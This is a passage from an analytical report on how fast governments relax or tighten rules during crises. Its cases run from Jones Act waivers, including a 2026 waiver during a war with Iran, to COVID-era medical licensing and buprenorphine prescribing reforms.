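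The first waivers related to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill came on 29 June 2010, 70 days after the rig exploded on 20 April, but the law was blocking very little. The admiral in charge of the response told Congress that the department had dealt with each request within ten days. Foreign ships were already helping to clean up the oil, and they didn't need a waiver because the well was so far offshore.

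### The Iran war waiver of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. By 18 March, petrol averaged $3.84 a gallon, about 80 cents more than a month earlier, according to *Trump temporarily waives the Jones Act to try to lower gas prices* (Wise, 2026).

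The Department of Homeland Security issued a 60-day waiver on 17 March at the request of the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department. The White House announced the waiver on 18 March, and the customs agency published instructions on 19 March. The lag is 17, 18 or 19 days, depending on which date is used as the end point.

The waiver probably took legal effect on 17 March. U.S. Customs and Border Protection gives that date in *Implementation of Jones Act Waiver Issued to the Department of War* (2026), where it also asks for details from anyone who had already begun a voyage under the waiver. But International Trade Insights (2026), a law blog, gives the effective date as 18 March. Traders also needed the list of 659 product categories that came with the instructions, so for many of them the waiver became usable on 19 March.

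Seward & Kissel's *Customs and Border Protection Publishes Implementation of 60-Day Jones Act Waiver* (2026) describes a waiver broader than earlier ones, which had mostly covered petroleum on particular routes. The new waiver applied across the country and included coal, natural gas and fertiliser, and shippers did not have to apply for each vessel.

The government has extended it three times:

- On 24 April, it added 90 days from 18 May. According to Lewis (2026), in *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*, the list of goods grew to 671 categories.
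- On 10 August, it added 90 days from 17 August, with a much shorter list of goods and a review of every voyage.
- On 13 November, it added 90 days from 16 November and kept the review. This extension runs to 14 February 2027.

In *White House extends Jones Act waiver through mid-November*, Bikales and Hawkins (2026) attribute the August change to pressure from shipbuilders and their allies in Congress. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Updated Guidance #4* (2026) sets out the new procedure. Before a voyage, the shipper describes the ship, cargo, dates and ports, and explains how the trip serves national defence. The Maritime Administration then asks American operators whether they have a suitable vessel, normally giving them 24 hours to reply. The Department of War decides whether the foreign ship may sail.

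The waiver therefore stayed in force without a gap, but from August it no longer exempted anyone automatically. A record of only whether the waiver was in force would omit this partial tightening.

Shippers were slow to use the waiver at first. Lewis counts 30 reported uses by 4 May and 63 by 26 May. MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) reports that by November there had been about 300 uses under the blanket waiver and about 48 since August. That is roughly two a day under the blanket waiver and one every two days since August, a fall of about 72%. *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver* (Murray, 2026) gives a decline of 73%.

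The review may not be the only cause, since the list of eligible goods shrank on the same day. The recent count may also be too low. The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents American operators, complains that the government often publishes records of voyages weeks or months late.

That association and the American Maritime Partnership, another industry group, opposed the November extension. They argued that repeated exemptions discourage investment in American ships, because investors cannot rely on the protected market, and contradict the administration's promise to rebuild American shipbuilding (Schuler 2026, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*).

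Dlouhy (2026) reports in *Trump To Extend Shipping Waiver For Oil, Fertilizer For 90 Days* that oil and chemical companies supporting the waiver told the government that it had lowered the cost of moving crude, fertiliser and other goods. A White House official said California had received 23 million barrels of additional products, compared with 8 million in the same period of the previous year.

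The waiver probably had little effect on fuel prices. Lewis, a maritime lawyer who opposes it, cites an estimate of less than a fiftieth of a cent per gallon. That estimate used data from March and April, when few ships had sailed under the waiver, but other analysts also expected savings of only pennies.

### Why this waiver took longer than those after hurricanes

Seventeen days is a long time for a power that needs only a request and a signature. The government has not published the request, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the delay came before it. But Homeland Security must grant a request from the defence secretary, which suggests that most of the delay did.

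The tighter legal test is one possible cause. *Jones Act Waiver Issued in Response to Iran Conflict* (Pribyl, Kaasik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the secretary must now find "an immediate adverse effect on military operations" and tell Congress that there are too few American ships. The White House said the waiver would help to keep airfields and military bases supplied. Preparing that case may have taken some time, but it can hardly account for most of the 17 days. The Colonial waivers took less than a week even though Congress had already tightened the law, while the Harvey waiver took 14 days under the old law.

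The nature of the shock seems a better explanation. A hurricane can close refineries and pipelines in a day and cause a regional shortage that ships can relieve. Within three days of Katrina, many companies had asked for waivers and the department was receiving reports of rationing. The Iran war instead caused a worldwide shortage, which moving American oil between American ports cannot fix. Prices rose over several weeks, and the case for a waiver grew stronger as they did.

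The waiver's breadth may have added to the delay. It opened far more of the protected market than an 18-day exemption for petroleum, so American shipowners had more to lose. The administration also had its own shipbuilding policy to defend.

The response was fast compared with those during earlier wars abroad. President George H. W. Bush ordered a Jones Act waiver on 16 January 1991, 167 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The first waivers connected with the Libyan conflict came on 8 July 2011, almost five months after the uprising began. But in both cases the waivers accompanied sales from the government's emergency oil reserve, and there was no reserve oil to ship until the government decided to sell it. Bush released the oil and waived the law in the same order, and the 2011 waivers began 15 days after the government announced the sale.

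### Changes that needed a new law or procedure

Energy and supply shocks have also led governments to loosen rules that officials could not simply waive. These changes took between a month and almost two years.

| Shock and trigger | Rule relaxed | Instrument | Legal effect | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil production cuts, 17 October 1973 | Limits on the Alaskan pipeline route and further environmental review | New statute | 16 November 1973 | 30 |
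| US infant formula recall, 17 February 2022 | Requirements for imported formula | Enforcement discretion | 16 May 2022 | 88 |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | German permits for gas terminals | New statute | 1 June 2022 | 97 |
| Same trigger | EU permits for renewable energy | Emergency regulation | 30 December 2022 | 309 |
| Same trigger | EU permits for renewable energy, permanent change | Ordinary directive | 20 November 2023 | 634 |

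Congress had done most of the work on the 1973 statute before the oil crisis, which helps explain why it took only 30 days. Oil companies had wanted a pipeline across Alaska since 1969. In February 1973 an appeals court blocked it because the route was wider than a 1920 law allowed. By early August, both chambers had passed bills to remove that obstacle. The Arab producers' oil cuts, and the embargo on the United States that followed within days, pushed Congress to agree on the final text.

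The Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act approved the route, declared that no further environmental review was necessary and restricted lawsuits. It became law 280 days after the court ruling, and that interval is a better measure of how long Congress took to remove the obstacle. The embargo shortened the last stage by an unknown amount.

Germany was much less prepared. It had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine, and it depended heavily on Russian pipelines. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two terminals on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion. The law that let authorities skip environmental assessments for some terminals and shorten public consultation took effect on 1 June, 94 days after the announcement. Those 94 days are therefore a fairly direct estimate of how long a determined government needed to pass a new permitting law and bring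 it into force.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to permanently speed up permits for renewable energy. The directive needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the EU member states. On 9 November the Commission also proposed a temporary regulation under an emergency power that lets the member states act without Parliament's vote. The regulation was in force 51 days later. Its measures included a three-month limit on the permit process for most solar panels on buildings and other structures.

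The directive took effect almost 11 months after the regulation, and member states then had until July 2024 to put its permitting rules into national law. The emergency power saved time, but the Commission did not propose using it for permits until 258 days after the invasion.

Even the quickest legal instrument can come late, as it did in the infant formula shortage of 2022. In February Abbott, the largest American manufacturer, recalled formula made at its Michigan plant, which then stopped production. Foreign formula could not easily fill the gap, because the FDA requires manufacturers to give notice 90 days before selling a new product and to meet American standards for nutrients and labels. On 16 May the agency invited foreign manufacturers to apply for case-by-case leniency.

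The FDA could do this without a vote in Congress. It had first hoped that other American plants would make up the loss, but by early May roughly 40% of formula products were out of stock in shops. Most of the 88 days were therefore recognition or decision lag.

### One rule in many shocks, many rules in one shock

Unlike the Jones Act record, Copeland's list shows how quickly the federal government relaxed different rules after the same hurricane. Environmental officials loosened fuel standards one day after Katrina came ashore. Two days after landfall, truck drivers carrying fuel could work longer hours, and after four days foreign airlines could help with the evacuation. President George W. Bush suspended minimum wage rules for federal reconstruction contracts after ten days.

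The list contains 15 relaxations if we leave out extended deadlines and count the fuel standards once. The next table shows them alongside the other two groups.

| Comparison | Cases | Shortest lag | Median lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones Act waivers since 2005 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Federal rules relaxed after Katrina | 15 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Changes needing a new law or procedure | 5 | 30 | 97 | 634 |

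The first two rows are surprisingly similar. If officials could already suspend a rule, knowing which rule it was would not have narrowed the forecast much. The 11-day maximum is partly artificial because Copeland finished the list three weeks after landfall and did not claim that it was complete. The list therefore omits slower relaxations, and it does not cover rules that agencies kept. The third row mixes different rules, countries and crises, and its five cases are too few for the median to mean much, but its shortest lag is still longer than any in the other two rows.

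The Katrina list also includes the Medicare licensing rule. The health secretary suspended it just 3 days after the hurricane because the flooded city's need for out-of-state doctors was immediately obvious. A later secretary waived the same rule 54 days after the first American COVID-19 case.

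## Why are some rules relaxed in days, some after years and some never?

The health secretary had the same power to waive the Medicare licensing rule after Katrina as in 2020, so legal powers alone cannot explain why one waiver took 3 days and the other 54. Five factors plausibly matter: whether an official can already suspend the rule, how sudden and visible the shock is, how many bodies must agree, whether an organised group gains from the rule, and whether the government can undo the change later. There are few cases and these factors tend to occur together, so the most useful evidence comes from pairs of cases that differ in one factor but are alike in most other ways.

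### The ordinary pace of lawmaking

Major US regulations normally take one to four years, depending on the sample. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, timed 361 rules issued between 2005 and 2014 that each affected the economy by at least $100 million. The median was 401 days from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda to its final publication. Almost half took less than a year, but about 11% took more than five. The agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year, and the air pollution office two and a half years. The workplace safety agency finished only four such rules, which took a decade on average.

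Other counts are higher. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that rules of this size take 2.4 years on average, and that those finished in 2015 took 3.4. Public Citizen is a consumer group that wants faster regulation, but much of the gap probably comes from its use of an average, which a few very slow rules can raise a lot. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules as case studies. They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

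These figures overstate how long the procedure has to take, because an agency with no deadline has little reason to hurry. According to the Cato Institute, the Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its banking and health insurance laws within about two years.

In Britain, a bill passes through fixed stages with customary gaps between them. The gaps listed in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* add up to roughly 70 to 80 days across both chambers, not counting holidays or disputes between them. In the Canadian parliament just before the pandemic, the average government bill took over 250 days from introduction to royal assent, according to the Mulroney Institute (2023).

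It is harder to measure how long the US Congress takes to pass a law. The Pew Research Center found that the average Congress between 1987 and 2021 had passed only about 13.4% of its two-year output by its first August recess, about seven months into the term. That shows when in a term laws tend to pass, but not how long each one took.

### How much faster is a crisis?

The next table divides the ordinary time by the time in a crisis. The ratios are simple calculations from published dates.

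| Procedure | Ordinary time | Crisis example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bill, introduction to last stage | 70–80 days at least | Coronavirus Act 2020, 6 days | 12–13 |
| EU permit rules for renewable energy, proposal to legal effect | 551 days (directive of 2023) | Emergency regulation of 2022, 51 days | 11 |
| Major US regulation, start to publication | 401 days (median) | Medicare rule of 6 April 2020, 24 days | 17 |
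| Canadian government bill, introduction to assent | Over 250 days (average) | Expedited COVID-19 legislation, 1 day | Over 250 |

The American ratio is the roughest because its two counts start from different kinds of event. The ordinary count starts when an agency lists a rule in the agenda, while the 24 days for the Medicare rule start with the president's emergency declaration of 13 March. If the count started with the health secretary's declaration of 31 January, the rule would have taken 66 days and the ratio would be 6. The Canadian ratio compares the fastest possible case with an average that includes bills that were not urgent.

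A determined government can speed up the formal procedure by a factor of roughly ten. This estimate covers only rules that governments chose to rush. The speedup across all rules that got in the way during a crisis would be lower, since many of them never changed.

The ratio also applies only to the time after somebody has proposed a change. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020 and it finished its last stage on 25 March. Britain had announced its first cases 48 days before the bill was introduced, so even instant passage would have cut only 6 days from the 54-day lag. A forecaster who divides an ordinary rulemaking time by ten will therefore tend to underestimate the lag, because the ordinary figures leave out most of the time before anybody decides to act.

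Governments saved time mainly by cutting consultation and analysis. The OECD's *Regulatory quality and COVID‑19*, which relies largely on what officials said at a May 2020 seminar, found that many countries exempted urgent measures from the usual study of costs and benefits or accepted a short description instead. Norway cut public consultation on some measures to two or three days, although unions and industry groups helped with the drafting. The Scottish Parliament passed its first coronavirus act in a single day. The Dutch government shortened the normal steps instead of using a special procedure.

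US agencies similarly used the "good cause" exception to public consultation. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that they issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal in the ordinary years from 2013 to 2025, and 55 in response to COVID-19. But much of this increase was emergency spending and did not relax any rules, since 30 Small Business Administration rules from 2020 and 2021 concerned a loan programme for small firms.

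Laws passed quickly are not especially likely to loosen rules, either. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) identified more than 30 bills that ministers had rushed through Parliament in 20 years. A law professor told the committee that this was under 5% of all bills. Some bills in the committee's longer list relaxed rules. In 1931 Parliament took one day to release the Bank of England from its duty to sell gold at a fixed price. In 1980, when prison officers were refusing some duties, Parliament took a day to let the government hold prisoners in temporary accommodation and stop bringing unconvicted prisoners to court. But the list also includes anti-terrorism laws that passed about as quickly after bombings, and a 1991 law against dangerous dogs that went through the Commons in one day.

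### Which of the five explanations holds up?

The evidence is clearest for visible need, because the two Medicare waivers involved the same rule and the same legal power. Katrina made a shortage of doctors obvious at once, whereas in February 2020 hardly anyone yet saw one, even though the virus was in the news every day. A visible disaster is therefore not enough if people can't yet see the need for the particular change. In the infant formula shortage, too, the FDA eased imports only once shops were running out.

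The explanation has exceptions. Harvey was as visible as Katrina, yet the shipping waiver took 14 days instead of 3.

Standing authority makes a lag of a few days much more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. It matters most when officials already want to act. In the energy and supply cases, waivers under existing powers took a median of 4 or 5 days, compared with at least 30 for changes that needed a new law or procedure. But Truman waited 174 days in 1950 to sign a proclamation, and Congress passed a new banking law in a day in 1933.

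The two European permit measures offer the best comparison of how the number of bodies that must agree affects speed, because only the slower one, the directive, needed the European Parliament's agreement. But the directive was also permanent, while the regulation was temporary, and it covered far more, so the 500 extra days cannot all be due to one more body. Alaska's statute on medical licences also took longer to follow the state's emergency declaration than the other nine states' orders took to follow theirs.

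Involving more institutions adds little delay when all of them are alarmed. A witness from the legal charity JUSTICE told the Lords committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years where Parliament had refused a government's request to rush a bill. Formal coordination between agencies may also reduce delay somewhat. In 2020, bank-level relief came about 20 days sooner in countries with a coordinating body, though that estimate is very uncertain.

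Organised groups seem to affect how far a rule is loosened more than how quickly. In 2020 most governors let in practitioners from other states, but far fewer let advanced nurses do more of the work that doctors traditionally control. American shipowners are at least as well organised as doctors, but the government has usually suspended their protection within a week of a hurricane. Those waivers were short and narrow, so the industry lost little from them. The long, broad waiver of 2026 met much more resistance, and the government cut it back in August. British engineering unions, which could stop production, did delay a change for months in 1915.

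Rules are probably relaxed faster when the change can be reversed, because opponents have less to lose. The munitions law of 1915, for example, promised to restore the unions' old practices. The OECD reports that most governments described their crisis laws in 2020 as temporary, and exemptions from impact assessment appear to have been mainly for temporary measures. The two AIDS-era changes to drug rules were permanent and took years. But the international accounting board made a permanent change 28 days after Lehman failed, and the Alaskan pipeline law of 1973 approved a pipeline that nobody could easily remove. Temporary changes also tend to rely on standing authority, so it is hard to tell whether that or reversibility explains their speed.

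All five explanations concern the speed of a change that officials want. They are much less help with rules that officials decided to keep.

### Two rules that held

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. An ordinary vaccine trial must wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance, so a challenge trial can in principle give an answer faster and with far fewer people. Three academics proposed such trials for COVID-19 at the end of March 2020. Within months, tens of thousands of people had volunteered through a campaign group, and 35 members of the US Congress had urged health officials to consider the idea.

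No US statute banned these trials, but researchers needed permission from the drug regulator and an ethics committee. No approved trial infected volunteers with the virus in 2020. Britain approved the first one on 17 February 2021, 323 days after the proposal and ten weeks after it began vaccinating the public. That study gave the virus to a few dozen unvaccinated young adults to find out how much was needed to infect them, and did not test a vaccine.

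Several of the five conditions favoured quick approval. The emergency was obvious, regulators already had the power to approve, and no industry depended on a refusal. But the death of a healthy volunteer, unlike a waiver, cannot be reversed, and in 2020 doctors had no reliable cure. A death might also have made the public more suspicious of vaccines.

The benefit was also uncertain. Researchers would first have had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. Meanwhile, ordinary trials were moving quickly because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer's main trial began in late July, and the company reported strong protection on 9 November. Supporters could reply that officials did not know in April how soon the ordinary trials would finish, and that preparing earlier would have been a small expense in case they were slow.

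The other rule requires American fuel suppliers to use a minimum volume of renewable fuel each year, much of it ethanol made from corn. In the summer of 2012 a severe drought pushed up corn prices, and ten governors asked the Environmental Protection Agency to waive the requirement, arguing that it diverted corn from livestock farmers who needed it for feed. The EPA (2012) invited comments on 30 August and received nearly 30,000. It refused the request on 16 November, as the environmental policy institute EESI (2012) reported.

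The U.S. Congress had allowed such a waiver if the fuel requirement would severely harm the economy of a state, a region or the country. Harm from the drought itself did not count. The agency modelled 500 scenarios, and in 89% of them a waiver made no difference, because fuel companies would have used as much ethanol anyway. In the other 11%, it lowered the price of corn by an average of 58 cents a bushel. The agency had rejected a similar request from Texas in 2008 for much the same reasons.

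The EPA relaxed fuel standards one day after Katrina, when refineries were closed and the standards were keeping usable fuel off the market. It had a comparable power during the 2012 drought, but refused to suspend the ethanol mandate after concluding from its modelling that doing so would hardly help. The refusal looks like the work of the corn lobby only if that modelling was wrong.

Officials rejected the change 78 days after inviting comments. In a dataset of lags, this case differs from one in which officials never made a decision, and treating it as censored would wrongly imply that approval was still coming.

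### Crises that made rules stricter

After some disasters, governments wanted stricter rules. The dates below are when the president signed the two statutes and when the two sets of nuclear rules took effect.

| Trigger | Stricter rule | Date | Days from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany, 27 November 1961 | US drug makers must prove that a drug works | 10 October 1962 | 317 |
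| Three Mile Island accident, 28 March 1979 | US reactors need emergency plans for the surrounding area | 3 November 1980 | 586 |
| Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on US banks and financial markets | 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011 | New Japanese standards for reactors | 8 July 2013 | 850 |

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Before 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. A law passed that year also required good evidence that the drug worked and made the company wait for the FDA's approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, so Congress had a bill ready when the scandal made it popular.

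The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, released little radiation, but it exposed badly trained operators and confused evacuation plans. The US regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year. Its later rule on emergency planning let local governments obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never opened commercially, largely because the county would not join an evacuation plan.

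Japan's response to Fukushima is the hardest of these cases to explain by economic need. Nuclear plants had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity, and their closure forced it to import expensive gas. Japan therefore had a strong reason to restart reactors under the old rules, but it replaced the regulator and required operators to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis. The first reactor restarted under the new standards in August 2015.

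The new requirements took longer than most relaxations, probably because someone had to decide what to require. Simple prohibitions can be much faster. Within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down.

The 2008 financial crisis loosened some financial rules and tightened others. Within seven months of Lehman's failure, accounting boards had given banks more room to avoid reporting losses. The Dodd-Frank Act then subjected large banks to closer supervision and stricter standards. Regulators had finished 26 major rules under the act by the end of 2012, according to the Cato Institute. International standards also required banks to hold more capital.

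### Do financial crises lead to liberalisation?

Many economists have argued that crises make reform possible by weakening the groups that block it. *Financial crises and liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 and found that financial rules generally tightened at first after a crisis and later loosened again.

The study's index runs from 0 for a fully controlled financial system to 1 for a fully liberal one. It averages seven scores, which cover controls on credit, interest rates, entry into banking and international capital flows, as well as state ownership of banks, bank supervision and securities markets. Stricter supervision counts as less liberal. The data include 105 banking crises, 121 currency crises and 38 sovereign debt crises.

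The first test compares the index in the five years before a crisis and the five years starting with the crisis. The effect is *β*₁ − *β*₀, where *β*₀ and *β*₁ are the estimated differences from other years before and after a crisis. The model includes a separate long-term trend for each country, because countries that were liberalising unusually slowly or quickly might have been more likely to have a crisis.

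On average, a crisis lowered the index by about 0.03, a small change compared with the average score of 0.58. Sovereign debt crises had the largest effect, at 0.064, followed by currency crises at 0.036 and banking crises at 0.021.

A second test follows countries for ten years after a banking crisis. The index fell by about 0.02 at once and stayed there for roughly three years. Countries then began to liberalise again and caught up with other countries five or six years after the crisis. State ownership of banks changed most. Controls on credit appeared in the first two years and then faded, while extra controls on capital flows lasted up to four years.

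A crisis can also split governments and give more parties a veto, which could stop reform for a long time. In their VoxEU summary, Saka and colleagues argue that in that case the damage should have lasted. The recovery fits better with governments taking emergency measures and withdrawing them later.

Part of the initial fall comes from how the study dates crises. Laeven and Valencia's database, which it uses, counts major nationalisations among the signs of a banking crisis, and nationalising a bank automatically lowers the index's score for state ownership. Saka and colleagues report similar results with another list of crises, but that list is also based partly on government takeovers. The falls in the scores for credit controls and securities markets are therefore better evidence that governments tightened rules.

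They found no clear effect within the European Union. The sample there was small, and EU law may have prevented members from bringing back some controls.

The study provides little evidence about the lags described in earlier sections, because a temporary cut in a capital requirement would hardly show up in a yearly index of broad policy. If a country let its banks hold less capital for six months and nationalised two of them, the index would record only a move away from liberalisation.

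### Blocking the remedy or failing to prevent the harm

Governments tend to relax rules they see as blocking the remedy and tighten rules they see as having failed to prevent the harm, and most of these cases fit that pattern. Medical licensing rules kept doctors away from patients in 2020, but nobody thought lax licensing had caused the pandemic. Weak reactor standards, by contrast, looked like a cause of the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 banks persuaded officials that accounting rules were making the panic worse, while the public blamed thin capital and poor supervision for the crisis itself. The regulator thought the ethanol rule neither blocked the remedy nor had failed to prevent the harm, and left it unchanged.

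Challenge trials do not fit this distinction, because the safeguards stayed in place even though supporters of the trials presented them as an obstacle to the remedy. Regulators may never have accepted that description, since they expected the ordinary trials to succeed. But defending the distinction this way makes it very hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that officials did not really see a surviving rule as an obstacle. A better explanation is that the safeguards protect people from being harmed by the remedy itself. Relaxing them would have risked the lives of identifiable people, rather than money as with a procurement rule, and officials would have been blamed.

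Thalidomide is an awkward case because it led Congress to tighten an American rule that had already prevented most of the harm. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence, though the company had given samples to many doctors. Congress acted because the near miss showed how much had depended on one stubborn official.

Bank supervision may be another exception. Saka and colleagues found weak evidence that it becomes looser some years after a banking crisis, and suggest that banks lobby successfully once the public stops paying attention. Blame for the crisis may therefore only delay the loosening of a rule.

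The distinction is most useful if a forecaster applies it before knowing what happened to the rule, by asking early in a crisis who is being blamed and whether the people harmed are asking for the rule to be removed or enforced. Sometimes the answer is both, as in February 2020, when the FDA's control over tests was holding up laboratories that wanted to help, but the CDC's faulty first test was a good argument for checking tests carefully.

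## How soon was a relaxed rule used, and how long did it stay relaxed?

After a government loosens a rule, people may take months to use the change, and some never do. Five months after Britain's munitions law of 1915, Lloyd George was still complaining that few employers had tried to change the old craft rules. Researchers have measured take-up much more precisely for the health care rules relaxed during COVID-19, because insurers and pharmacies record visits and prescriptions.

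### Remote therapy across state lines

*Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers with out-of-state tele-mental health care* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) uses insurance claims from 2019 to 2021 for about two million people in and around Chicago, St. Louis and Davenport, Iowa. All three metropolitan areas straddle a state border, so many residents already saw a clinician in another state. Everyone in the sample had commercial insurance, had seen a mental health clinician in person in 2019 and had a COVID-19 diagnosis.

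The three areas cover parts of five states, and all five waived their licensing requirement for out-of-state clinicians. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin also waived a second rule, which required a clinician to have an existing relationship with a patient before treating them remotely. Illinois kept that rule, so Koumpias and colleagues could estimate the effect of waiving it by comparing the change in the other four states with the change in Illinois. They had no comparison group for the licence waiver, so they could only compare the months before April 2020 with the months after.

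After the licence waivers, remote visits to out-of-state clinicians rose by 0.84 percentage points as a share of all mental health visits, from a base of about 0.05%. They still made up only about 1% of the total in 2020 and 2021. The relationship waiver had no clear effect on that share. It led established patients to hold more of their out-of-state visits remotely, but had no clear effect on new patients, whom it was meant to help.

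The licence waiver thus seems to have mattered more, but the estimate of its effect is probably too high, because the pandemic was pushing all kinds of care online. In April 2020 more than half of the mental health visits in the sample were remote. Out-of-state visits fell by about 12 percentage points as a share of remote visits, because remote care within states, which needed no licence waiver, grew even faster. The estimate for the relationship waiver has a better design, but it rests on only five states, and its results conflict across the three areas studied. Out-of-state remote care rose with the waiver around Chicago and fell around Davenport and St. Louis.

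Remote care peaked in April 2020, the first full month of the licence waivers. Clinicians who already had patients and a video link therefore probably took a few weeks at most to start using the waivers.

### More prescribers, but hardly more patients

Buprenorphine is a drug that reduces opioid cravings and the risk of a fatal overdose. Until 2023, American clinicians needed clearance from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), officially called a "waiver", to prescribe it for addiction. Doctors first had to complete eight hours of training, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to complete 24. Each clinician had to apply for the waiver, which capped the number of patients they could treat with the drug at 30, 100 or 275.

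Spetz, Hailer and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in US Clinician Waivers to Prescribe Buprenorphine Management*, used DEA files from mid-2018 to the end of 2021 to count the clinicians cleared to prescribe buprenorphine. The number of cleared clinicians grew by an average of 4,234 a quarter before the pandemic and 3,133 a quarter during it.

In April 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians who would treat no more than 30 patients. The number of 30-patient clearances should have jumped if training had been the main obstacle, but it rose by only 157 in the last quarter of 2021, compared with an average of 3,287 a quarter before the pandemic. The 157 is a net figure, so it understates the number of newcomers. Some clinicians left the group when they moved up to a higher limit, and the two higher groups were growing faster than before. The fall from 4,234 to 3,133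 is also weak evidence about the training rule, because four of the seven pandemic quarters came before the government relaxed it.

Christine, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements*, linked DEA files to pharmacy records for 33 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, so they could tell which clinicians cleared to prescribe buprenorphine went on to do so. The training exemption began on 28 April 2021, but no clinician could get it until June because the application software needed updating. That alone delayed take-up by at least 34 days.

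A year later, the number of clinicians cleared to prescribe buprenorphine was 5% to 8% above its earlier trend in every state except Ohio. The number who prescribed it was clearly above trend only in Kentucky, by about 3%, and was below trend in Ohio. The number of patients was clearly above trend only in Massachusetts, by less than 2%. Even after the change, 27% to 41% of cleared clinicians, depending on the state, prescribed buprenorphine to anyone in these communities.

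Kentucky had the largest percentage rise in clinicians cleared to prescribe, even though a state rule still required the training. Something other than the shorter route to prescribing must therefore explain part of the increase.

The U.S. Congress then abolished the clearance, effective January 2023. The University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in December 2023, about 11,500 more than a year earlier. But the number of patients stayed close to its 2022 level, which was between 810,000 and 830,000 a month. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025) found no change in the trend of the state's monthly prescriptions after either reform.

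*Assessing the initial impact of X-waiver elimination*, an analysis of electronic health records, reports a more favourable result. The share of newly diagnosed patients who started the drug rose from 18.8% to 19.6% after the repeal. The paper reports that, after statistical adjustment, the odds of starting rose by 14%, but the unadjusted shares imply a rise in the odds of only about 5%.

### When the rule is not the main constraint

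The buprenorphine rules had little effect on the number of patients because the legal limit was far above actual use. Spetz and colleagues calculated that clinicians could have treated 6.57 million patients at once in late 2021 if every cleared clinician had treated the maximum number allowed. In 2022 about 820,000 people a month received the drug, one eighth of that capacity. A higher limit could therefore do little nationally, though some towns may have had no cleared clinician.

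Money was one of the main limits on prescribing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The research found that between 2018 and 2024, buprenorphine prescribing grew by 27.3% in states that widened Medicaid eligibility during that period and fell by 2.1% in states that never did. Some states also limited prescribing by nurses, required insurers' approval before treatment or did not let pharmacies fill prescriptions from remote visits. The repeal may have helped more than the totals suggest, because at about the same time states resumed the Medicaid eligibility checks they had paused during the pandemic.

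Clinicians also lacked time and support. A Michigan programme gave primary care clinics free consultations and training. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose soon after the programme reached a county, but not in counties still waiting for it. Several of the University of Michigan researchers who studied the programme also helped to run it, but its staggered start makes the comparison fairly convincing.

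Forecasters repeat the reformers' mistake if they blame an activity's slow growth entirely on the most visible rule. Opponents of the clearance reasonably called it a nuisance, and more clinicians prescribed once it was gone. But patients also needed insurance, a clinic with room for them and a pharmacy that would fill the prescription.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

Physical products can take longer still, because somebody has to build them. In February 2005, Marine commanders urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles that could protect troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The Pentagon had several ways around its normal buying rules, including the rapid acquisition authority that Congress had created four months earlier. But that authority was capped at $100 million a year, which would have paid for only roughly 70 vehicles at the eventual average cost of about $1.4 million.

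At first, the law was less of an obstacle than the Marine Corps' decision that adding armour to its existing Humvees would be enough. Commanders spent the next 18 months asking for something stronger. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009) reports that 21 months passed between the first request and the first contract, which the Marine Corps awarded without competition.

The next table counts from that contract. The figure for July 2008 comes from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008).

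| Date | Progress | Months after first contract |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | First contract, without competition | 0 |
| February 2007 | First deliveries, and approval for wider production | 3 |
| May 2007 | Programme becomes the Pentagon's top priority | 6 |
| October 2007 | Initial operational capability | 11 |
| July 2008 | About 6,600 vehicles with troops | 20 |
| July 2009 | 13,848 vehicles with troops | 32 |

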